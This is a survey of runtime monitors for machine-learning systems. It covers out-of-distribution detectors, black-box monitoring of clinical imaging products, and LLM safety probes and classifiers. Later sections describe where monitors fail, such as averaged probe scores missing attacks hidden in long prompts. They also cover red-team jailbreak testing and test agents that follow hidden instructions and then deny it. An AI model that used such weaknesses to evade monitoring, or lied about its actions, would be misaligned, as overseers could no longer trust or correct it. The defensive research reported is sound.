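A low ClaFR score marks an input as suspicious. Suppose a network has three activations and its final layer ignores the third. The activations (3, 4, 0) and (3, 4, 12) then give identical logits, so a monitor that uses only the outputs cannot tell them apart. Their ClaFR scores differ, however, with 1 for the first and 5/13, or about 0.38, for the second.

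The table shows average AUROCs over five sets of unfamiliar images, for two networks trained on ImageNet. The averages were recalculated from the results for the individual sets, because several of the averages printed in the paper don't match those results.

| Monitor | Needs training data | ResNet-50 | MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | No | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| ClaFR | No | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Neco, which compares activations with their main directions in the training data | Yes | 0.87 | 0.80 |
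| Nearest neighbours | Yes | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Mahalanobis | Yes | 0.62 | 0.46 |

Training data may still help a monitor. The Mahalanobis distance did worse than chance on several of the image sets, which suggests that this version was poorly suited to these networks. Yahiaoui and colleagues obtained 0.90 with nearest neighbours on a ResNet-50, though their test images were partly different. On the smaller CIFAR datasets, ClaFR led the best competitor by less than 0.01. Still, an operator who can download a model but not its data has better options than the energy score.

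ClaFR still needs some familiar images to set its threshold. Paper titles can be confusing about which data a method needs. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for examples of unfamiliar inputs, but its method still uses the network's training data.

### Public and artificial substitutes

Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, built a monitor for a reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training. They didn't need the reward model's exact training data. On a public benchmark, the reward model picked the better answer in 98 percent of chat comparisons but only 58 percent of reasoning ones, so they treated chat as familiar and reasoning as unfamiliar. As with validated local data, measured accuracy defines what is normal.

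The monitor was a single extra layer trained on the last activations of the reward model, which was left unchanged. The familiar training examples were chats from the benchmark, and another language model wrote the unfamiliar ones. The monitor classified 94.8 percent of test examples correctly, compared with 95.2 percent for a version trained on real examples of reasoning.

Chat is easy to tell from mathematics and code. When the differences were subtler, artificial examples were a poorer substitute for real ones. In another experiment, Abbas and colleagues trained a complete language model to recognise when a text showed a different kind of harm from those in its familiar data. At a threshold that accepted 95 percent of familiar texts, the version trained on artificial examples missed 56 and 66 percent of the unfamiliar texts in two tests. The version trained on real examples missed 22 and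 51 percent, and the energy score missed over 92 percent in both. The designer also has to tell the generator what sort of text to write, which means guessing what the monitor will encounter. Varied examples help, because a detector trained on artificial hate speech and mathematics problems also caught programming problems.

For images, a list of class names can replace the reference pictures. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs, can measure how well a picture matches a phrase. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (2022) uses it to reject pictures that don't belong to any class on the list. An operator could run such a detector beside a closed classifier without knowing anything about the classifier's training data.

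However, *COOkeD* (2025) reports that CLIP's accuracy drops sharply on satellite images and close-ups of textures. A small ResNet-18 trained on textures was much better than CLIP at detecting similar but unfamiliar ones. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that CLIP-based detectors also did significantly worse under changed conditions and on more realistic datasets. A factory or hospital should therefore test a CLIP-based detector on its own images before using it.

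### What is unfamiliar to a model trained on the web?

CLIP's training data probably include examples of most everyday objects. If an operator lists only "cat" and "dog", a CLIP-based detector should reject a picture of a frog, even though the training data probably include frogs. If the operator adds "frog" to the list, the detector should accept the same picture, although neither the model nor its training data have changed. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, conclude that the traditional definitions of out-of-distribution (OOD) no longer fit. For these detectors, OOD means "not on the user's list", which is closer to violating a specification than to differing from the training data.

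Unknown training data also make test results harder to interpret. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) warns that CLIP may have learned the supposedly unfamiliar categories during training, and recommends testing on specialised images such as pathology slides. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, makes a similar point about robustness. A model may do well on a benchmark because the benchmark resembles its training data, then fail when the user's goals or the form of the interaction change.

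A chatbot or an image-describing model has no list of classes to define which inputs are unfamiliar. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) shows how much effort it takes to be sure that an input is unfamiliar to a model. The researchers trained a small language model from scratch on children's stories written by GPT-4, which they expected to contain no spelling mistakes, and then gave it stories with one typing error in some of the words. The same test would not work for a model trained on the web, because its training data would already include many typing errors.

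*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a substitute definition of out-of-distribution (OOD) data for models that combine images and text. It counts an object as OOD if it is incidental to the scene or appears in an unusual form, since training probably gave such objects little attention. To find examples, the researchers selected objects that several image-text matching models matched poorly with their names. Ten current models did worse on the resulting questions. But the procedure selects objects that some models already handle poorly, so it may be better at predicting errors than at identifying what the training data lacked.

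Training in several stages complicates the matter further. Developers first train a language model on a huge collection of text, then on examples of instructions and good answers, and then on people's preferences between answers. Wang, Liu and colleagues point out that an input can be familiar from one stage but not another. A programming question in an odd format may require only facts from the first stage but resemble nothing in the second. The model may then fail to follow the instruction despite having the necessary knowledge, and giving it more facts would not help.

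Even knowing all of the training text might not improve a monitor much. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, using RedPajama, a family of language models with a public training collection of 1.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They counted how often phrases from each question and answer appeared in the collection, then used the counts to predict whether the answer was wrong. Half of the answers in each test were wrong, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The table compares the best classifier that used only the model's probability for its answer with the best one that also used phrase counts.

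| Questions | Probability only | With phrase counts |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 77.6% | 78.1% |
| CoQA (answers found in a given passage) | 71.2% | 72.8% |
| NQ-Open (general knowledge) | 64.2% | 73.3% |

Only the gain on NQ-Open is large, and it is uncertain because results there varied widely between the five runs. The second classifier also received the model's probability for the question, so the phrase counts may not account for all of the improvement. Phrase counts are a crude measure of what a model has learned because they miss the same fact in different words. Zhang and colleagues also found that very common answers were often wrong, which they attribute to the model repeating stock phrases, so a high count is not always reassuring.

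## How do buyers monitor a model whose supplier keeps it closed?

Car makers and hospitals often buy learned components as finished products, so they receive neither the training data nor the activations. In *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten practitioners who work on safety-critical machine learning and listed 17 challenges based on the interviews. Eight of the practitioners came from five companies, in fields such as telecommunications, automated driving and industrial cameras, and two were academic researchers.

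Four interviewees said they could see only a model's inputs and outputs. One, who develops and tests automated driving functions, explained why: "we have a supplier and they don't want to tell us". When the car behaves wrongly, the developer can't tell whether the fault is in classification, planning or execution.

### From trade secrets to unexplained confidence scores

Heyn and colleagues connect several of the challenges in a chain:

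1. The supplier protects its intellectual property, so the buyer can't see the model's inner states.
2. Without the inner states, engineers can't write a failure model, which describes how a fault in one part spreads until the system fails.
3. Without that insight, they can't relate the model's confidence score to its actual performance.
4. Without clear performance measures, they can't say how varied the training data should be or when a monitor should raise an alarm.

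The interviews support the first step best, although the paper quotes only one person who blames a supplier. That person also calls a neural network a black box "in itself", so full access might not have produced a failure model either. Heyn and colleagues inferred the links by comparing how the interviewees worded their statements. They did not compare buyers who had access with buyers who didn't, and they knew of no earlier study of how trade secrets affect monitoring.

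The third step is the weakest, because a buyer can relate confidence to performance without the internals. Suppose the buyer labels 1,000 images and finds that the model is right on 700 of the 720 with a confidence above 0.9, but on only 150 of the other 280. Accuracy is then 97 percent in the high-confidence group and 54 percent in the rest. To measure this, the buyer needs labels and a product that returns a confidence score, but not the model's activations. The internals might help explain the errors or predict whether the relationship will hold in new conditions.

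Ten interviews can't show how common the problem is, especially since the companies' own contacts proposed the people to interview. Some of the other challenges would remain even if suppliers disclosed everything. For example, cars have little spare computing power for a monitor, and one interviewee observed that a second opinion also removes some correct detections.

### Five networks that check a closed product

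Hospitals face the same problem with software that reads medical images. According to Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, every radiology model cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and used in hospitals is a black box. They built a monitor for one of these models, a product that checks CT scans for bleeding inside the skull. The product outputs yes or no and marks suspicious slices, but its supplier discloses neither the architecture nor the training data.

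The Stanford researchers trained five networks of their own to do the same job as the product. The networks have different architectures and learned separately from 18,370 labelled scans, which the Radiological Society of North America had released for a 2019 competition. Each network gives a yes or no for every new scan, and the monitor, called the ensembled monitoring model (EMM), counts how many of the five agree with the product. For the steering ensembles that Grewal and colleagues tested, the alarm score was instead the spread of the ensemble's own answers.

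The count determines what the radiologist sees:

| Product's answer | Increased confidence | Similar confidence | Decreased confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haemorrhage | 5 agree | 3 or 4 agree | 0, 1 or 2 agree |
| No haemorrhage | 5 agree | 1 to 4 agree | 0 agree |

When the product reports no haemorrhage, the monitor flags the scan only if all five networks report one.

Fang and colleagues tested the monitor on 2,919 scans from their own institution, 1,315 of which showed a haemorrhage:

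| Vote | Product right | Product wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five networks agreed with the product | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

The product was wrong on 592 scans, or 20 percent. The detailed counts imply that 532 of these errors were missed haemorrhages and 60 were false positives, so it found only about 60 percent of the haemorrhages in this test. A monitor that flagged every scan with any disagreement would have caught 77 percent of the errors but also flagged 36 percent of the correct answers.

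### Accuracy gains and false alarms

To estimate the benefit, Fang and colleagues assumed that a radiologist reviews every scan marked "decreased confidence" and always corrects the product's mistakes. They resampled the scans to simulate clinics where 30, 15 or 5 percent of patients have a haemorrhage.

The largest reported gain is a relative gain of 38 percent, for positive answers in the 5 percent clinic. Without the corrections, about 46 of every 100 positive answers in such a clinic would be right, and with them about 63 would be. The paper compares the 38 percent with a false-alarm rate of 0.14 percent, but the two figures seem to have different denominators. The gain covers only positive answers, while the false-alarm rate fits the counts only if it is a share of all scans, or nearly all. The fourth column of the table puts the errors on the same basis as the false alarms. This column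 is not in the paper but is calculated from the reported gains and the product's error counts.

| Patients with a haemorrhage | Product's answer | Reported relative gain in accuracy | Errors flagged, share of all scans | False alarms, share of all scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Haemorrhage | 4.7% | 0.8% | 0.89% |
| 15% | Haemorrhage | 11% | 1.0% | 0.45% |
| 5% | Haemorrhage | 38% | 1.1% | 0.14% |
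| 30% | No haemorrhage | 3.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| 15% | No haemorrhage | 1.4% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| 5% | No haemorrhage | 0.41% | 0.4% | 1.4% |

For positive answers in the 5 percent clinic, the monitor still raises about eight genuine alarms for each false one. In the 30 percent clinic, it raises about as many false alarms as genuine ones.

For negative answers, Fang and colleagues conclude that the gain outweighs the false alarms only in the 30 percent clinic. This conclusion depends on counting a needless review as equal to a corrected error. In the 5 percent clinic, a radiologist would look again at about five scans to find one haemorrhage the product missed, and many hospitals might consider that a good use of time.

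The figures imply that the monitor flagged about 20 percent of the product's errors and fewer than 3 percent of its correct answers over the whole test set. These results may slightly overstate the monitor's performance, because the researchers appear to have chosen the agreement levels using the product's accuracy on these same scans. They obtained similar results with an open-source model after retraining it on half of the competition scans and training the five networks on the other half.

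### When all six are wrong

On the 138 scans where all five networks repeated the product's mistake, the monitor gave the radiologist a recommendation to be more confident. These 138 mistakes were 23 percent of the product's errors, and 117 of them were missed haemorrhages. Most of the scans showed either a very faint haemorrhage or something that closely resembles one, such as a calcification or a tumour.

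Voting works best when the networks make different mistakes. If each of the five networks had an independent 20 percent chance of missing a haemorrhage that the product missed, all five would miss only 1 in 3,125 of those haemorrhages. In the test, all five missed 22 percent of them. Different architectures don't help much if the haemorrhage is barely visible on the scan.

Shared training data could also produce shared errors. The competition's licence forbids commercial use, but Fang and colleagues don't know whether the supplier used the competition's scans. A buyer who can't see the product's training data can't tell how independent its own networks are of the product. Fang and colleagues suggest training the monitor on artificial scans of difficult cases. This might help with haemorrhages that are faint but visible, but not with those that leave no trace in the image.

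### What the builders still needed

The monitor uses nothing from the supplier except the product's answers, but its builders needed a great deal of their own:

- They had to know exactly what the product was meant to detect, so that their networks could learn the same task.
- They needed thousands of labelled scans. The paper reports that the benefit of more data began to level off at around 10,000.
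- They needed labelled scans from their own hospital to choose the agreement levels.
- They trained the networks on a server with four powerful graphics processors.

A hospital with all of this could almost build its own detector, so the method is most realistic when a public dataset exists for the task or when one institution builds a monitor for many others. Fang and colleagues also propose using language models to extract labels from existing radiology reports, which would reduce the labeling work.

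Because of this independence, a product update doesn't make the five networks obsolete. The hospital would still have to check the agreement levels, since a new version may make different mistakes.

In the policy brief *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) report that the monitor's performance also differed by gender, age and race. They suspect that some groups were too rare in the training data or differed from the patients in the test. A hospital that chooses data to stand in for a supplier's unknown data becomes responsible for such gaps.

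### Looking for change across many patients

A hospital without labelled scans can still look for changes in a product's inputs and answers. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested this with two commercial products that report findings on chest X-rays. They installed the monitoring software at two NHS trusts, which run public hospitals in the UK. "Federated" means each trust processes its own X-rays and shares only summaries. Several of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, which makes the software. The study simulated live operation with old X-rays, 898 from the first trust and 564 from the second.

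FAMOS monitors the images, the products' answers, and how often clinicians accept those answers. For the images, it uses RAD-DINO, a public model from Microsoft, to turn each X-ray into a vector of numbers, which it then reduces to 27 uncorrelated components. If $z_j$ is the number of standard deviations by which an X-ray differs from the average on component *j*, its alarm score is

$$T^2=\sum_{j=1}^{27} z_j^2$$

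The monitor's score is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the average X-ray, computed with a public model's activations instead of the product's. An ordinary score is around 27, and the threshold was 53.3.

At the first site, 78 X-rays exceeded the threshold. Luis and colleagues state that 90 percent of these had real quality problems, although their breakdown covers only 66 of the 78, or 85 percent. The most common problem was a badly positioned patient. Readers can infer little about the hospital from the number of alarms alone, because the rule for setting the threshold flags somewhat under 10 percent of the X-rays used to set it. Luis and colleagues also didn't test whether the products made more errors on the flagged images.

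For the answers, FAMOS first estimates how likely a product is to report a given finding in a patient of a certain age and sex. It then looks for evidence that the odds have doubled or halved. If the expected probability is *p* and the odds have changed by a factor *R*, each answer adds

$$W = y\ln R-\ln(1-p+Rp)$$

to a running total, where *y* is 1 if the product reports the finding and 0 if not. With *p* = 0.2 and *R* = 2, a positive answer adds 0.51 and a negative one subtracts 0.18. The total therefore tends to fall while the product reports the finding in a fifth of such patients, and to rise if the share reaches a third.

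Most findings were stable. The first product triggered three alarms, including one for reporting calcification of the aorta less often than expected, and the second triggered one. Neither supplier updated its product during the study, so any real change must have come from the patients or the images. Some alarms may also have occurred by chance. Each chart had a 5 percent probability of a false alarm, and Luis and colleagues did not adjust for the number of charts. With 20 findings and two directions, one would expect two false alarms per product.

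### What clinicians' agreement reveals

In FAMOS, four clinicians at each site also accepted or rejected the products' complete output for 180 X-rays, in ten sessions over three months. At the first site, experienced radiographers accepted about 72 percent throughout. At the second site, doctors late in their specialist training did the reviews alongside their clinical work. Their acceptance rate rose from roughly 70 to 82 percent, according to the fitted model.

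The rise could mean that the doctors had learned when the products were right, or that they had begun to accept answers without checking. Luis and colleagues call the second possibility automation bias and acknowledge that their data can't separate the two because they don't include correct answers. No individual reader's record showed a statistically clear change.

Automation bias is a particular concern for a hospital that treats clinicians' agreement with a product as a sign of accuracy. If clinicians increasingly defer to the product, their agreement with it rises even when its accuracy doesn't, and they report fewer of its errors. EMM doesn't have this weakness because its networks don't take the product's answers as input.

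The platform deleted its raw monitoring data after 30 days, and the researchers tried to extract the second site's data too late. All the results on images and answers therefore come from the first site. Luis and colleagues recommend that hospitals decide in advance how long to keep such data, since they may need it to investigate an incident.

### What hospitals do in practice

These monitors are still largely research projects. For *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States in 2024. Ten were not monitoring their AI products, mostly because the products were still on trial. The sample probably overstates how common monitoring is, because Chow and colleagues chose radiologists with experience of AI or an interest in it.

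The most common method was to compare the product's answers with the radiologists' written reports afterwards. This needs no access to the model, but it takes a lot of time, and a report can be wrong or ambiguous. One radiologist had software that extracted the diagnoses from the reports. Others gave users a way to flag mistakes. One participant objected that an agree-or-disagree button isn't really monitoring, because some people never click it and those who do tend to record errors rather than correct answers.

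Help from suppliers varied, and one radiologist had received no suggestions for monitoring. Suppliers can also lack information. They have a legal duty to track how their products perform after sale, but hospitals' privacy rules can prevent them from seeing the patient data they would need. Most participants thought both sides should share the responsibility, and one did not want suppliers to "mark their own homework". Two thought hospitals should receive compensation for the feedback they give suppliers.

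*Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) found a similar situation in 21 interviews with clinicians, computer scientists, legal experts and specialists in medical data. Nearly all the interviewees knew that models can get worse over time, but none described a well-funded, structured plan for maintaining them. Many professions help introduce a model, but nobody is clearly responsible for checking it later. One interviewee recalled a laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months until a researcher happened to notice.

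Owens and colleagues suggest that some of this ignorance is deliberate, because institutions are not always liable for harm they say they never knew about. Interviews about other people's motives are weak evidence for that, but several participants described colleagues who knew of the problems and went ahead anyway because they feared being left behind.

Hospitals might not monitor much even if suppliers opened their models. Teams that build their own models offer a comparison. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners, mainly in banking and online retail. Participants in six of the groups tracked statistics of the model's predictions, such as the share of positive answers, and those in five tracked statistics of its inputs. The paper's catalogue of what they record has no entry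 for activations or gradients. The comparison is loose because many of these models seem to use customer records rather than images, but it suggests that access alone doesn't lead people to build monitors that use it.

### Imitating the closed model

A buyer can also build a model to stand in for the closed one. The buyer sends the product many inputs, records the answers, and trains a second model, called a surrogate, to reproduce them. The buyer can then inspect the surrogate's internals. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey of safety methods for neural networks, describes surrogates simple enough for people to read, such as decision trees, sets of rules and linear formulas.

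A global surrogate imitates the model on all inputs, while a local one imitates it only near a single example. LIME, a local method, divides an image into patches, hides various combinations of them and fits a linear formula to the model's outputs. Suppose a network's confidence that an image shows a car drops from 90 percent to 30 percent when the headlights are hidden, but only to 85 percent when the sky is hidden. LIME then gives the headlights a much larger weight. The method still works if the product returns only yes or no, but each query provides less information.

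Houben and colleagues list four ways to judge a surrogate:

- *Accuracy*: how often it gives the correct answer on new examples.
- *Fidelity*: how closely it approximates the original model.
- *Consistency*: whether repeated training gives similar surrogates.
- *Comprehensibility*: whether the rules are few and simple enough to understand.

These goals conflict because a small set of rules can rarely reproduce a large network's behavior. The rules also need inputs that people can interpret. Individual pixels aren't interpretable, and LIME's patches don't always correspond to meaningful objects.

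A high-fidelity surrogate may not reproduce the product's errors. Suppose the product is right on 95 of 100 scans, and the surrogate agrees with it on 95. The five disagreements could be the five scans the product gets wrong, with the surrogate giving the correct answer on each. The surrogate would then be right on all 100 scans, and studying it would reveal nothing about how the product fails.

Even a surrogate that matches every recorded answer may rely on different features of the scans. For example, every haemorrhage in the buyer's scans might be bright and also push the middle of the brain to one side. If the product relied on the brightness and the surrogate on the displacement, they would agree on every scan. But if a new patient had a bright calcification and no displacement, the product would wrongly report a haemorrhage. The surrogate would not report one and its activations would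 look ordinary, so a monitor fitted to those activations would accept the product's error.

Activations from a substitute model can sometimes be useful, as Bhardwaj and colleagues found when their robot probe used PaliGemma's. But the robot's own model is built on PaliGemma, so the two probably represent images in similar ways. A buyer of a closed product usually doesn't know which public model, if any, the product is built on.

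A surrogate is also a poor replacement for the five networks in EMM. Those networks learned from experts' labels for the scans, so they could disagree with the product. A surrogate learns from the product's answers, and the better it imitates them, the less often it disagrees, even when the product is wrong.

Surrogates are more useful for deciding what to test. If a decision tree suggests that the product rarely reports a haemorrhage on scans with thick slices, the hospital can collect labelled scans of that kind and count how many haemorrhages the product itself misses.

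## Who can monitor a large language model, and with what information?

Access to a large language model varies from user to user. The developer has white-box access, which means it can read everything the model computes, and so does anyone who runs an open-weight model. A business customer who sends text to the model through the provider's API receives text back, sometimes with token probabilities.

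### What each party can observe

| Signal | Developer | Customer using an interface | User running open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Yes | Normally no | Yes |
| Token probabilities | For every possible token | From some interfaces, for a few tokens at each step | For every possible token |
| Reasoning text | In full | In full, as a summary or not at all | In full |
| Final answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
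| Model updates | Knows about each one | Depends on the provider's notices | Decides when to install one |

A company that rents an open-weight model from a hosting service belongs in the middle column, because the host runs the model.

Interfaces differ most in the second and third rows. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that a fair number, but far from all, return log-probabilities (the logarithms of token probabilities). Providers have a reason to withhold these, since Charnock and colleagues point out that an outsider can use them to work out details of a model's architecture, such as the size of its hidden layers. A customer has to check the documentation for the exact model it plans to use, because a monitor built on log-probabilities stops working if the next model doesn't return them.

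Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which can show what they are about to do. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study from OpenAI, tests how well a monitor can judge a model from this reasoning. The monitor did better when the researchers asked the model follow-up questions and also gave the monitor the reasoning behind the model's replies. OpenAI now publishes such results in its models' system cards and has released much of the test material, although some tests rely on private data. These results may not apply to a customer who sees only a summary of the reasoning, because the summary may omit the sentence a monitor needs to judge the model correctly.

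A user of open weights needs software that reads activations while the model serves requests. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes a free library for this. The user lists the layers and token positions to read. A monitor can then either stop a response before the next token or run alongside the response without delaying it. The user chooses whether the response continues or stops if the monitor takes too long.

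### Linear probes on activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. To build one that detects harmful requests, a developer:

1. runs the model on labelled conversations and records the activations at each token;
2. fits a weight for each activation, so that harmful conversations score high and harmless ones low;
3. sets a threshold using other conversations;
4. computes the score at every token while the model is in use.

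For a linear probe, the score at token *t* is a weighted sum of the activations $h_t$ plus a constant, and the logistic function σ turns it into a probability:

$$s_t = w\cdot h_t + b, \qquad p_t=\sigma(s_t)$$

Suppose a model has three activations, the weights are (0.8, −0.5, 1) and *b* is −1.5. The activations (2, −1, 0.5) then give a score of 1.6 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 1.1, which corresponds to a probability of 75 percent.

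One high score could be a fluke, so the monitor has to combine the scores of many tokens, and how it does this can greatly affect what it catches. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on very long prompts made mostly of computer code. A linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99 percent of the attacks. For example, if 100 harmful tokens score 5 and 10,000 harmless ones score −1, the average is −0.94, close to the −1 that an entirely harmless prompt would get.

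The alternative is a running average that gives the most weight to recent tokens:

$$m_t = \alpha s_t + (1-\alpha)\,m_{t-1}$$

With α = 0.5 and a starting value of 0, the scores −2, −2, 6 and −2 give running averages of −1, −1.5, 2.25 and 0.13. If the last score is 6 instead, the running average reaches 4.13, so a threshold of 3 flags two high scores in a row but not one. In the Gemini test, a linear probe that used the highest running average missed 2 percent of the long attacks but flagged 14 percent of harmless long prompts, compared with 0.5 percent for the plain average. Kramár and colleagues chose a nonlinear probe that learns which tokens to weight most heavily and takes the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens. It missed 3 percent of the long attacks and flagged 1.2 percent of the harmless prompts.

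Probes add little computation because the model already computes the activations they read. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a probe that reads 46 layers of 4,096 activations needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

### Classifiers that read inputs and outputs

A separate classifier is a second model, usually a language model, that reads the text going into and out of the monitored model. An input classifier receives only the request, and an output classifier receives only the answer. Cunningham and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, replaced this pair with an "exchange classifier" that reads both together. The combination matters because an answer such as "Mix equal parts and heat slowly" is harmless after a question about caramel but not after one about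 explosives. The exchange classifier reads the request first, then checks the answer in batches of tokens as the monitored model writes it.

Paid testers tried to extract dangerous information about weapons from the protected models. They found 0.019 serious failures per thousand attempts with the old pair and 0.009 with the exchange classifier. The lower figure is based on only two failures, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The exchange classifier also needed 50 percent more computation than the pair.

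A customer can build a monitor for a closed model if the monitor needs only text. The customer can give a written policy to an existing language model or train a classifier on labelled examples. The main drawback is having to run a second model on every exchange.

### What developers run in production

Developers reduce that cost by letting a probe decide what the larger classifier reads. In Anthropic's production design, a linear probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the system combines the two raw scores:

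$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

A probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3 give a combined score of −0.25, so a low classifier score can outweigh a mildly high probe score. Cunningham and colleagues ran this system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month. It would have refused 0.05 percent of queries, and it needed about a fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier. The paper compares this refusal rate with 0.38 percent for a system from 2025, but the paper's own exchange classifier had refused slightly less, 0.038 percent. None of these figures is a false-alarm rate, since some of the refused queries may have been harmful.

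Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes Google DeepMind now runs in Gemini. In their tests, using a probe for most prompts and passing the 8 percent with the least certain probe results to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave fewer errors than using either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for models still in training or testing. Probes check every token, and automated investigators examine whatever the probes flag, including the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI estimates that the whole system uses roughly 20 percent as much computing as the activity it monitors. Even when the probes use very little computing, thorough monitoring can require a lot if the later stages are computationally intensive.

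### Harmful requests

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) compares a probe with text monitors on the same conversations. The researchers, at Reflection AI, built the probe for the company's own model, Beam. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and a memory that carries information from earlier tokens. The text monitors were three general-purpose language models, which received a written policy and scored each passage from 0 to 100.

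The main test contained 6,282 long conversations in which a model used tools. A language-model judge divided them into passages and labelled 25,004 harmful and 91,585 harmless. The researchers also tested on 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless standalone requests. Each cell shows the share of harmful items caught, then the share of harmless items flagged.

| Test | Probe | GLM-5.3 Flash | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
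| Whole conversations | 94%, 5.4% | 91%, 5.3% | 93%, 5.9% |
| Passages | 93%, 10.8% | 61%, 5.1% | 73%, 7.2% |
| Passages, stricter threshold | 65%, 1.6% | 37%, 1.6% | 28%, 0.9% |
| Isolated requests | 79%, 5.7% | 77%, 3.3% | 76%, 2.9% |

The probe and the better text monitors are nearly tied on whole conversations, but the probe is better at finding the harmful passage. In the paper's summary, the probe caught 93 percent of harmful passages and the text monitor caught 73 percent, but at those thresholds the probe also flagged more harmless passages. The comparison with GLM-5.3 Flash is fairer at the stricter threshold, where both flagged 1.6 percent of harmless passages. There the probe caught 65 percent of the harmful ones and GLM-5.3 Flash caught 37 percent.

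On isolated requests, all three text monitors did better than the probe at false-alarm rates below 10 percent. The probe also flagged 0.56 percent of 3,217 ordinary, harmless coding sessions, while no text monitor flagged more than 0.09 percent. However, the text monitors judged each session as a whole, while the probe scored every token.

The comparison doesn't isolate the value of activations, because the probe also learned from more than a million passages labelled by the same process as the test passages, and the text monitors had no such training. Alfano and colleagues acknowledge that only their probe is a specialist. The probe's design also matters, since a version without memory of earlier tokens caught only 50 percent of harmful passages at the stricter threshold.

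The probe added only a small extra load to the system serving Beam. When it shared one of the model's four graphics processors, output fell by 4.8 percent with 64 simultaneous users, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Moving the probe to a fifth processor limited the loss in total output to 0.6 percent, but output per processor fell by about a fifth.

Cunningham and colleagues came closer to a fair test of access, because they trained their text classifiers on similar data to their probe. The test used about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to extract information about weapons, and they set every threshold to refuse 0.1 percent of ordinary conversations. The probe did better than the smaller of two text classifiers and almost as well as the larger, but it also flagged more harmless scientific questions. Combining the probe with the larger classifier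 worked best, because the mistakes of those two overlapped less than the mistakes of the two text classifiers. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier study from the same company, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes performed about as well as a text classifier 2 percent of the size of the monitored model.

In the Gemini tests, language models given only the text and an instruction did better than the chosen probe. Kramár and colleagues scored each monitor by a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.0 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.2 percent and the probe 2.6 percent. Kramár and colleagues write at one point that a variant of the probe outperforms all the language models, but their results table gives that variant 2.5 percent. The probe is much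 cheaper, though, at less than a ten-thousandth of the language models' running cost.

It is useful to compare any probe with a much simpler monitor that reads only text. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) compares its probes with a classifier that only counts words and pairs of words. The task is to detect instructions that someone has planted in a document or web page for a model to read. If counting words works as well as a probe, the comparison doesn't justify giving the monitor access to the model's activations.

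### Deceptive answers

A false statement may look the same whether or not the model believes it, so access to activations should help most in detecting deception. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 conversations, half of which contained a statement the model should have known was false. They then tested the probes on models that were given a task and, in some runs, a hidden instruction to do something the user hadn't asked for.

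After each action, the researchers add a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They insert the answer "No" and record the probe's score, then do the same with "Yes". If the model has followed the hidden instruction, "No" is a lie and should score higher than "Yes". For example, scores of 0.9 for "No" and 0.2 for "Yes" differ by 0.7, which is suspicious, while scores of 0.3 and 0.25 differ by only 0.05.

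In SHADE-Arena, a test with 700 runs, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 and the best text monitor 0.977. In BashArena, with 3,140 runs, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. These differences are small. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave the text monitors the model's actions but not its reasoning, because they expect reasoning to become less informative in future models. A developer or open-weight user who can read the full reasoning today might get better results from a text monitor than these.

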